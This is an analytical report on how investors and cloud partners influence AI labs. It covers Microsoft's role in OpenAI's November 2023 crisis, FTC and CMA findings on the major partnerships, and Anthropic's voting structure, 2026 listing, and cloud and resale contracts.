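The job offer is the best-documented source of pressure. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Spread over 750 people, that is about $33 million each. Microsoft did not specify in its announcement how many "colleagues" it would take, but Piedmont Exedra (2026) describes an offer to every OpenAI employee, and the estimate suggests that Microsoft was prepared to hire that many.

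Microsoft's offer made it much cheaper for employees to leave OpenAI. Suppose an employee's shares were worth 100 under Altman and 40 without him, and the best other employer would pay her 30 to move. She would dislike the board's decision but stay. If Microsoft promised her the full 100, she would gain 60 by leaving. Once most of her colleagues planned to go, her OpenAI shares would be worth almost nothing, so even the offer of 30 would be enough to make her leave.

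Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models made the offer more powerful. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that the technology would not simply have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded. With the licence and the staff, Microsoft could have carried on much of the work itself. This weakened the directors' strongest possible reply, which was to let the company fail. Fortune (2023) reports Toner's view that even OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission. That could be right if a collapse slowed dangerous research or moved it somewhere safer, but it is much less plausible if the same researchers would have resumed work at Microsoft, where no non-profit could overrule management.

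Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had not yet paid all the money it had committed. The messages GeekWire published and Nadella's reported testimony include no threat to withhold the computing or the money. Acting on such a threat would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams.

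OpenAI had already reorganised its sales effort to satisfy Microsoft, so even without a threat, it knew what it might lose by defying its investor. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI must reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as large as $10 billion.

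Microsoft also had some formal power. Its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and dissolution. The known terms did not let Microsoft block the dismissal of a chief executive, but the board would probably have needed its consent to merge OpenAI with Anthropic or dissolve the company afterwards.

### Shares, the staff letter and lawyers

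Many employees had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. It is harder to establish how far this explains the revolt. Several researchers resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Sutskever, who owned shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them. Employees could have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board as well as a wish to sell, so the signatures alone do not establish their motives.

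Signing the letter was also a much smaller step than resigning, and the board gave way before anyone learned how many of the 750 signers would have left. The letter was not independent of the negotiations either. In their exchange on Sunday night and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She said it would make no difference because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

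The directors also faced legal pressure. Toner said a lawyer told her that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. She disagreed because she thought her duty was to the mission. The press reported that some investors were considering suing the directors. Investors would probably have struggled to win, since the non-profit had no duty to maximise their returns, but defending even a weak lawsuit would have been unpleasant for unpaid directors.

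### Who or what defeated the board

Many people concluded at the time that Microsoft had won, including Meyer (2023) in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Messages released since then support part of that view. Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the new board before he accepted it. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined. GeekWire's report on the unredacted messages says that when Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Microsoft suggested had a safety background, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem.

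However, Microsoft could not choose the board. It proposed 14 candidates, but none joined in November and only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the following March. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers became a director anyway. A week later, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that Microsoft would get no seat on the enlarged board, although it did receive an observer's place. The directors also appointed Shear on Sunday when they already knew that Nadella wanted Altman back, which is hard to explain if Microsoft alone decided the outcome.

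The staff revolt fits the timing better. The directors held out against Altman and Nadella over the weekend and gave way after nearly the whole company, including one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer explains why that threat was so believable. It gave the staff one place to go together, with their pay protected and access to the same models and computers. The offer may not have been essential, since Nadella feared that without it the staff would start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI.

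The board's silence helps explain why it had so few allies. Nadella said he never received a specific explanation and called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The directors had not consulted Microsoft or heard Altman's or Brockman's side beforehand. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" afterwards and seemed unwilling to tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Sutskever later called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

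A fuller explanation might have won over some of the 750 signatories, but it probably would not have saved the decision. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, even though they knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and had supplied much of the evidence for it.

The staff's threat to leave was probably the immediate cause of the board's defeat, and Microsoft's main contribution was to make that threat easier to carry out. If Nadella had backed Shear and refused to hire OpenAI's employees, the directors might have kept enough researchers to continue, since they would still have had the computers and the money. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had the legal power to reverse the dismissal, so Altman could return only because the directors agreed.

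## Board seats, observers and information rights: what the US and UK inquiries found

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, none of them represented Microsoft. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI had let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft never used the right, and the companies left it out of their 2023 agreements. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's in March 2023, eight months before the dismissal.

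The CMA and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both investigated how much influence cloud companies had over the labs they funded, to find out whether the partnerships could harm competition. Neither set out to study safety, but both could demand contracts and internal messages that outsiders had never seen, so their findings are among the best evidence of what a partner can learn and do.

### Who can see, delay or block a decision

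If a lab's managers need board approval to hold back a finished model for three more months of testing, a partner's power over that decision depends on which rights it holds. The table shows what each right usually allows, though individual contracts can differ.

| Right | What the partner sees | How it can delay the decision | Can it block the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Board papers, and most company records on request | By asking for more analysis or an adjournment | Only with enough other votes |
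| Board observer | Board papers and discussions, except those the board withholds | By raising objections, if the board lets observers speak | No |
| Consultation rights | Whatever the lab has to explain when it consults | By insisting that the lab hear its advice first | No |
| Information rights | The reports the contract specifies, often after the event | No formal means | No |

A director owes duties to the lab, even if a partner appointed her. She should not vote for an early release just because the partner wants the revenue, and she may have to leave the room when the board discusses the partner's contract. An observer usually owes the lab little beyond confidentiality, so he is freer to consider only the partner's interests. Partners get vetoes mostly from the terms of their shares or contracts. Microsoft, for example, got approval rights over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI this way.

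Even a board seat does not guarantee advance notice of a decision. Four of OpenAI's directors agreed to dismiss Altman without telling him or Brockman, who were also directors, and they could probably have kept the plan from an observer too.

### Microsoft's observer seat

According to the CMA, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave up that right in July 2024. Apple, which had agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices, had also planned to take an observer seat. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reported rumours that Apple would no longer do so, and linked both developments to growing scrutiny from competition authorities.

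Microsoft probably lost little by giving up its observer seat, apart from the chance to hear directors debate before they reached a decision. A spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and that stakeholders would have regular meetings, partly about safety and security. OpenAI's contract also required it to disclose certain things to Microsoft, though the CMA redacted what they were, and senior people at the two companies were in regular contact.

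The CMA counted Microsoft giving up the seat as a sign that its influence had limits. This is weak evidence because the CMA was then deciding whether Microsoft had too much control over OpenAI. Microsoft had an obvious reason to drop a visible right it could largely do without.

### How the FTC studied three partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose three partnerships were then the largest of their kind. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's report in January 2025.

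The orders required each company to provide contracts and to explain how its partner took part in decisions about developing, launching and discontinuing products, setting prices, giving customers access and hiring staff. Each company also had to list its regular meetings with its partner, along with any board seats or oversight rights.

To protect trade secrets, the staff left out or blacked out much of what they learned. They usually wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given term, which could mean one, two or all three. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the most intrusive terms all came from a single contract or were spread across several. In one case, the staff reported that a cloud company had input on some of its partner's affairs but blacked out which ones.

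### Money, consultation and exclusivity

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion at the time, and Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The staff confirmed from internal documents that more than one partnership shared revenue. According to press reports, this included revenue from labs' direct sales to their own customers. Some of the companies had considered in writing whether the cloud company might one day buy the lab outright, while others were less keen on the idea.

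At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The partners used these rights to varying degrees.

The exclusivity terms also varied. One cloud company said it had asked for parity with its partner's own service. It mainly wanted to receive models and updates at the same time, but it also wanted equal features, prices and marketing.

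As part of the circular spending, Anthropic had reportedly promised to buy at least $4 billion of cloud services from Amazon and at least $3 billion from Google, more than Google had invested. Such commitments reduce what an investor stands to lose. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab spends all of it on that company's services, which cost $3 billion to provide, the company has risked $3 billion for its stake.

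The staff found documents suggesting that several of the cloud companies saw their investments and the labs' cloud spending as linked, although at least one cloud company claimed publicly that the two were separate. One company listed the lab's large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

### What the partners learned

The cloud companies learned much about their labs through channels other than a board. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work inside the other's teams and spend most of their time there. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company tracked customer numbers for the lab's own API and its weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data.

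A partner with this kind of access may not need an observer to learn of a safety delay. Engineers who help train a model would probably notice a paused run within days, and weekly revenue figures would soon show the effect of a missed launch. An observer who attends only occasional board meetings might hear about the delay later, but could report the reason for it and how firmly the directors support it.

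The cloud companies also used the partnerships to catch up with the labs. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, and another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. A lab that fears this has a reason to share less about its unreleased models, possibly including their flaws. The cloud company might then sell a model to its customers without knowing enough about the model's risks.

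### The commissioners' partial dissent

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the staff's report but dissented from one chapter, on how the partnerships might affect competition. The staff wrote there, for example, that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to scarce computing. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff had written that analysing the effect on competition was beyond its scope. He told readers to skip the chapter or read it with great scepticism.

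Ferguson wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to reduce the threat those developers posed to them, but he also feared that hasty regulation would stifle a new industry. His objection to the forecasts is fair, but it does not apply to the contract terms, which the staff set out in a different chapter and which he thought the public deserved to understand. The chapter he rejected also contains some facts that do not depend on any forecast, such as the regular flow of sensitive financial information to at least one cloud company.

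### The UK's material-influence test

The CMA treated the partnerships as possible mergers. UK law allows it to review a deal if one company gains enough control over another and the businesses are large enough. Either the target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million when the CMA examined Google's partnership with Anthropic, or the two companies together must supply more than 25% of some product or service.

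The law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of votes. The next is de facto control, the practical ability to determine a company's policy, meaning its behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction. A partner that can choose a lab's plans has this level of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy significantly without determining it, which a partner may have if it can veto some of a lab's plans.

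Votes and board seats count as evidence of influence, but so do loans and supply contracts. In AI cases the CMA asks whether a lab depends so heavily on its partner for computing or distribution that the partner can influence its commercial policy. A supplier with no shares could in principle meet this test, which makes the test close to what economists call bargaining power. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA set out this approach in its decision on Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, where it accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence.

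### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

By October 2024 the CMA had decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation, according to the competition-law blog post *CMA decides that Amazon/ Anthropic does not qualify for investigation* (2024). Amazon had invested $4 billion, which could convert into non-voting shares in certain circumstances, and argued that it had not gained material influence. The decision alone does not prove that Amazon lacked material influence, because a partnership can also fail to qualify when the businesses are too small.

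The CMA reached the same result on Google's partnership with Anthropic on 19 November 2024 and published its reasoning on 24 December in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Its grounds were that Google had not gained the ability to materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy and that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, as Silicon Republic reported. Anthropic said afterwards that its investors did not diminish the independence of its corporate governance, according to Engadget's *The UK approves Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic*.

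Google, one of Anthropic's largest investors, did have some access to the company's decision-making. A side letter, an agreement alongside the main contract, gave Google the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to advise and address Anthropic about them. The companies signed the first version in October 2022. The UK regulator, the CMA, learned of these rights only 18 months later, in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Consultation rights elsewhere could be just as hard to discover.

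### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began examining Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, because it suspected that Microsoft's part in the events surrounding it had increased Microsoft's control over OpenAI. It formally opened a merger inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

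The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The time limit for reviewing the original deal had passed, so the CMA could no longer act on that finding and had to ask whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Microsoft therefore had a reason to admit to material influence, the lower level of control, and it did. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that. By September 2024, it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it.

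OpenAI may have had its own reason to change its account. It wanted to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. Since each company's statements suited its interests, the internal documents the CMA read are better evidence than those statements.

The CMA concluded from those documents that Microsoft used its position as OpenAI's largest funder, and its control of the computing, to pressure the lab. Microsoft's conduct had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI told Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests too. It found new investors, sold ChatGPT directly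 to Microsoft's business customers, and added features that worked with Google's file storage.

The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It relied particularly on the January 2025 changes to the partnership, which let OpenAI buy some of its computing elsewhere. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed parts of the partnership in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA helped to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft without ruling against the partnership, though OpenAI's growing need for computing would explain the January changes equally well.

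The CMA judged that Microsoft influenced the events of November 2023 at OpenAI but did not drive them, although Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft had very little direct contact with OpenAI's directors after they dismissed him.

The CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and stated that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) nevertheless reported the decision as a clearance. A newer UK law lets the CMA impose rules on companies with entrenched power in a digital market. In 2025 Macfarlanes expected the CMA to look at cloud services first and thought an investigation aimed at AI models unlikely for a year or two.

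### Commercial policy and safety decisions

A model's release date is part of a lab's behaviour in the market, so influence over the lab's commercial policy could extend to decisions to delay a release for safety reasons. But the CMA's published examples concern customers, partners and sales channels. None describes Microsoft pressing OpenAI to shorten its tests or release a model early, though the CMA blacked out many details of the pressure it found.

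OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. At the time, it was still denying that Microsoft had material influence over it, a denial the CMA did not accept. The claim about models has better support because the CMA itself described OpenAI as deciding which models to build and what research to pursue. The CMA made no similar finding about spending on safety.

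The authorities also had little reason to examine the joint safety committee, the one formal arrangement through which Microsoft is known to have taken part in safety decisions at OpenAI, and neither discussed it in what they published. Altman allegedly misreported to OpenAI's board which GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved. A competition regulator might even see the committee as a problem, since a cloud company that delays a lab's risky model also holds back a competitor.

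*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) suggested that the FTC might later study whether contracts between cloud companies and labs include terms or design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. Holyoak's concern was censorship, but an investigator would need to read the same clauses to learn whether a partner had asked a lab to strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards.

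## Amazon and Google in Anthropic: non-voting stakes, cloud contracts and sales channels

When the CMA decided in November 2024 not to investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic, Google had invested less than $3 billion in the company. Two years later, Google had invested about $33 billion and Amazon about $18 billion. Each owned roughly a seventh of Anthropic's shares, though neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters.

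The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, where all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked, alarmed Anthropic's investors and customers. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told those who asked that the same thing could not happen there. Time was less sure that the company could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in the previous year. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus and the November amendments contain enough detail to examine that doubt closely.

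### Who votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
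| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to a pension fund, for example, the fund could vote the shares.

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote. If Class A shareholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and that number rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. The founders decide by majority how to use the share, so any four of the seven can settle a shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final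 prospectus.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to elect the other three, so no partner can vote anyone onto the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees have made up a majority since 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, became a director. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

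Amazon and Google would have little voting power today even if their shares carried votes. Together they own 28.4% of Anthropic's stock, which would give them about 14% of the general vote while the Class F share exists. Their lack of votes will matter more after the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect all the directors not chosen by the trust. A bloc with more than a quarter of the votes could strongly influence the choice of those directors, but Amazon and Google will not have one because their shares are non-voting. Replacing directors would also take longer, because the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

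Although Class N shares normally carry no vote, Amazon and Google together could probably block a charter change that would harm the rights of that class. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on such changes, and Amazon holds 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%. They could not use this power to influence when Anthropic releases a model.

### Overruling the trust

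Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. If non-voting shares counted towards that supermajority, Amazon and Google could have made up a large part of it. Two companies that both supply and compete with Anthropic would then have had a say in whether the trust, its main safety body, survived.

The listing seems to have moved that power inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The founders' 50.1% is apparently not enough, because changes to the Class T share follow separate rules. Employees probably take part through their Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who joins a competitor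 loses those shares. Google therefore cannot acquire votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, and Anthropic's other founders and most of its staff wanted him back, the founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to bring Altman back, and Microsoft's job offer made their threat believable. Anthropic's employees would not need a partner to play that role. The rules that protect the trust from Amazon therefore protect a popular chief executive from the trust at least as well.

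The founders and employees also own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they have financial reasons to dislike a long delay. A trust that wanted to slow the company down for safety would need to keep the support of at least one of the two groups.

### How much Amazon has invested

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in several instalments, starting in 2023. In spring 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

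Press accounts of the prospectus differ on how much Amazon has already invested. NDTV Profit reports $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both pairs of figures add up to $33 billion, so the most likely explanation is that Amazon had already paid $5 billion of the additional $20 billion. NDTV Profit also mentions up to $15 billion of financing from Amazon, which is probably the rest of that $20 billion rather than extra money.

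Amazon releases the remaining money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

Part of Amazon's investment is still in convertible notes. In October, Amazon held notes worth $6.2 billion that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so Amazon has little reason ever to ask for repayment, and Mowshowitz describes the notes as already converted in practice.

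According to Asianet Newsable, the amended filing put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7%, or 23.8% if all its notes became shares. Yet Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. Amazon can waive the cap, but Anthropic said in the filing that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it.

The 12% cap and Amazon's 14.7% stake probably refer to different totals. The 14.7% is a share of the stock in existence after the listing, while a "fully diluted" count adds shares that employees and others may receive later. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the first count and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, so Amazon holds about 10.8% of the fully diluted total, which is below the cap. Converting every note would take Amazon well above 12% on either count, which would explain why it still holds notes.

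A cap that the investor can lift gives Anthropic little protection. It may be more useful to Amazon, which can keep its official stake low while regulators examine such partnerships and still benefit from the notes if Anthropic's value rises.

The notes also give Amazon more reason to avoid damaging Anthropic. In the earlier hold-up example, a partner with a 23.8% economic interest would lose about 6 on its stake for every 25 it extracted. It would still gain about 19 overall, so the stake reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

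### Google's money and its revenue targets

In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. According to Rijo, the contracts attached to the prospectus allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted.

By October, Google had invested about $23 billion and still had up to $20 billion to pay, according to Hindustan Times. It spent $10 billion of that remainder on shares at the listing, which brought its total to about $33 billion and left up to $10 billion to pay. Its stake after the listing is 13.7%, and it too has a cap that it can waive, set at 14.99%.

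| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake after the listing | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | 13.7% |
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Still promised | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Condition for further money | Computing capacity | Revenue |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110 billion by April 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |

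A revenue condition affects safety more directly than a capacity condition. Anthropic can meet a capacity milestone while it keeps a finished model in testing, but the model earns nothing until it is released. If Google's last $10 billion depended on a hypothetical target of $80 billion in annual sales, and Anthropic was on course for $82 billion, holding back a model could reduce sales by $5 billion. Anthropic would then miss the target and lose the investment.

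If Google didn't invest the $10 billion, Anthropic wouldn't have to give it shares or notes in return, and could now sell similar shares to another investor. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its listing raised much more. The condition could have put pressure on a company short of money, but today it gives Google little influence over Anthropic's release dates.

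### The listing and the private placement

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Trading opened the next day at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

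Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares at the listing price. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from the investment arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for most of the industry. Anthropic's wording in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* shows that Google had already promised its $10 billion.

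At $83 a share, the $26 billion bought less than 2.5% of Anthropic. The analyst Dan Ives thought that who bought the shares could matter more than how much they spent, because companies that sell Anthropic its chips and host its models now have a stake in its success. That could make a supplier slightly more willing to favour Anthropic when chips are short. Anthropic has already complained that TSMC could not always meet demand. But TSMC's $500 million investment is tiny next to its business with other customers, so it is unlikely to change who gets chips first.

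The listing made Anthropic less dependent on its partners for money, but it also gave them a new way to put pressure on the company. Amazon and Google can eventually sell their shares on the open market, and a large sale could push down the price. That would matter to Anthropic because it pays staff partly in stock and may want to sell more of it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company cannot sell freely for up to 365 days. Even after that, a threat to sell would be expensive to carry out, because every $1 fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion.

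### The cloud contracts

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 under a take-or-pay contract. It cannot cancel the contract unless Amazon materially breaches it, Mint reports.

The October prospectus lists minimums of $114.5 billion for Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure has grown by half since November 2025, when Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. The three contracts total about $269 billion, roughly 30% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic had committed overall by November.

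Anthropic calls Amazon its primary provider for training and its most important work, yet it has promised Google more money over a shorter period. It also relies on Google's TPU chips outside Google's own cloud. Anthropic expects to pay a further $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The equipment it leases through Broadcom also uses TPUs. Google could therefore influence Anthropic's supply through how it designs and allocates its chips, even where another company owns the data centre.

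These commitments are much larger than the partners' investments. For every dollar Amazon had invested by October, Anthropic had promised to spend about six on Amazon's cloud. Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that money, but the comparison suggests that it would have good reason to keep supplying Anthropic even if its stake became worthless, provided that Anthropic could still pay.

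Amazon also relies on Anthropic. It built its Rainier data-centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models, and its $110 billion depends on Anthropic surviving until 2036. A dispute that stopped Claude from running would hurt both companies. But Amazon is much larger and could use some of the capacity for its own models, while Anthropic would struggle to replace a whole campus at short notice.

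Anthropic has tried to limit this exposure by pooling its different types of chip. It can direct the pool towards research, customers or its own use of Claude, depending on the price and performance of each type, according to ANI's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). It also warns investors that moving work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Pooling makes it easier to place new work with whichever supplier offers better terms, but no other supplier could quickly take over everything that runs on Amazon's machines.

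### Selling Claude through competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers. In the first half of 2026 these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion.

Anthropic's fees to cloud companies and other resellers rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This accounted for most of the increase in its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, from $120 million to $3.2 billion. If nearly all of the $2.7 billion went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold. Reuters had calculated about 16 cents for 2025.

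The 35 cents is an upper estimate because other resellers received some of the money. The rise might mean that the cloud companies demanded better terms from a lab that needed their computing, but it could equally reflect a change in what customers bought. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, though a reseller's cut doubling as the lab grew more dependent on it would fit the hold-up theory well.

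The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through the clouds also depends on the accounting. Anthropic counts the full price that a cloud customer pays as revenue and records the cloud's fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's sales by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows normal practice, because it sets the prices and delivers the service. If the clouds did keep 35 cents on the dollar, counting only what reached Anthropic would reduce their share of its revenue from 48% to about 37%.

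At the end of 2025, the cloud providers were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier.

Customers also benefit from this arrangement, and many might never have bought Claude without it, because large companies often prefer to buy software through a supplier they have already approved. Anthropic told investors that the cloud providers' sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that any single organisation would struggle to match. Anthropic would therefore lose business if it withdrew from the clouds, even if all their customers liked Claude best.

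### The conflicts that Anthropic admits

Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It says relying on so few of them could create conflicts of interest and damage its access to computing. It also warns that they might promote their own models, and that their ties to Anthropic have attracted the attention of competition authorities.

Because the cloud companies resell Claude, they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic has warned investors that this knowledge could influence how much computing the companies allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude.

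Suppose Google learns that a bank pays Anthropic $10 million a year for a task that Google's own model, Gemini, could do almost as well. Google could offer the bank Gemini for $9 million. As a chip supplier, Google could also use sales data to estimate how much Anthropic earns from each additional chip, which would help it judge how much it could raise its price in the next contract before Anthropic would leave.

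A risk factor is weak evidence that any of this has happened. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic gives no example in these warnings of a cloud company misusing its prices. The warnings do show that Anthropic's lawyers considered the danger serious enough to disclose to investors.

### Influence without votes

The share structure prevents Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders from choosing directors, supporting an activist investor in a shareholder vote or electing a new board to reverse a safety decision. Amazon also cannot send an observer to board meetings. These limits make Anthropic more independent, especially in the distant future when the founders no longer have a majority.

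The partners' influence has always come mainly from their commercial dealings with Anthropic, not from votes. A cloud company could respond to an unwelcome decision by offering its newest chips to another lab first, promoting a different model to its customers or negotiating harder over fees. It would not need shareholder consent for any of these steps. Existing contracts may limit some of them, but Anthropic will need more computing capacity than it has already bought and will have to keep bargaining with the same companies.

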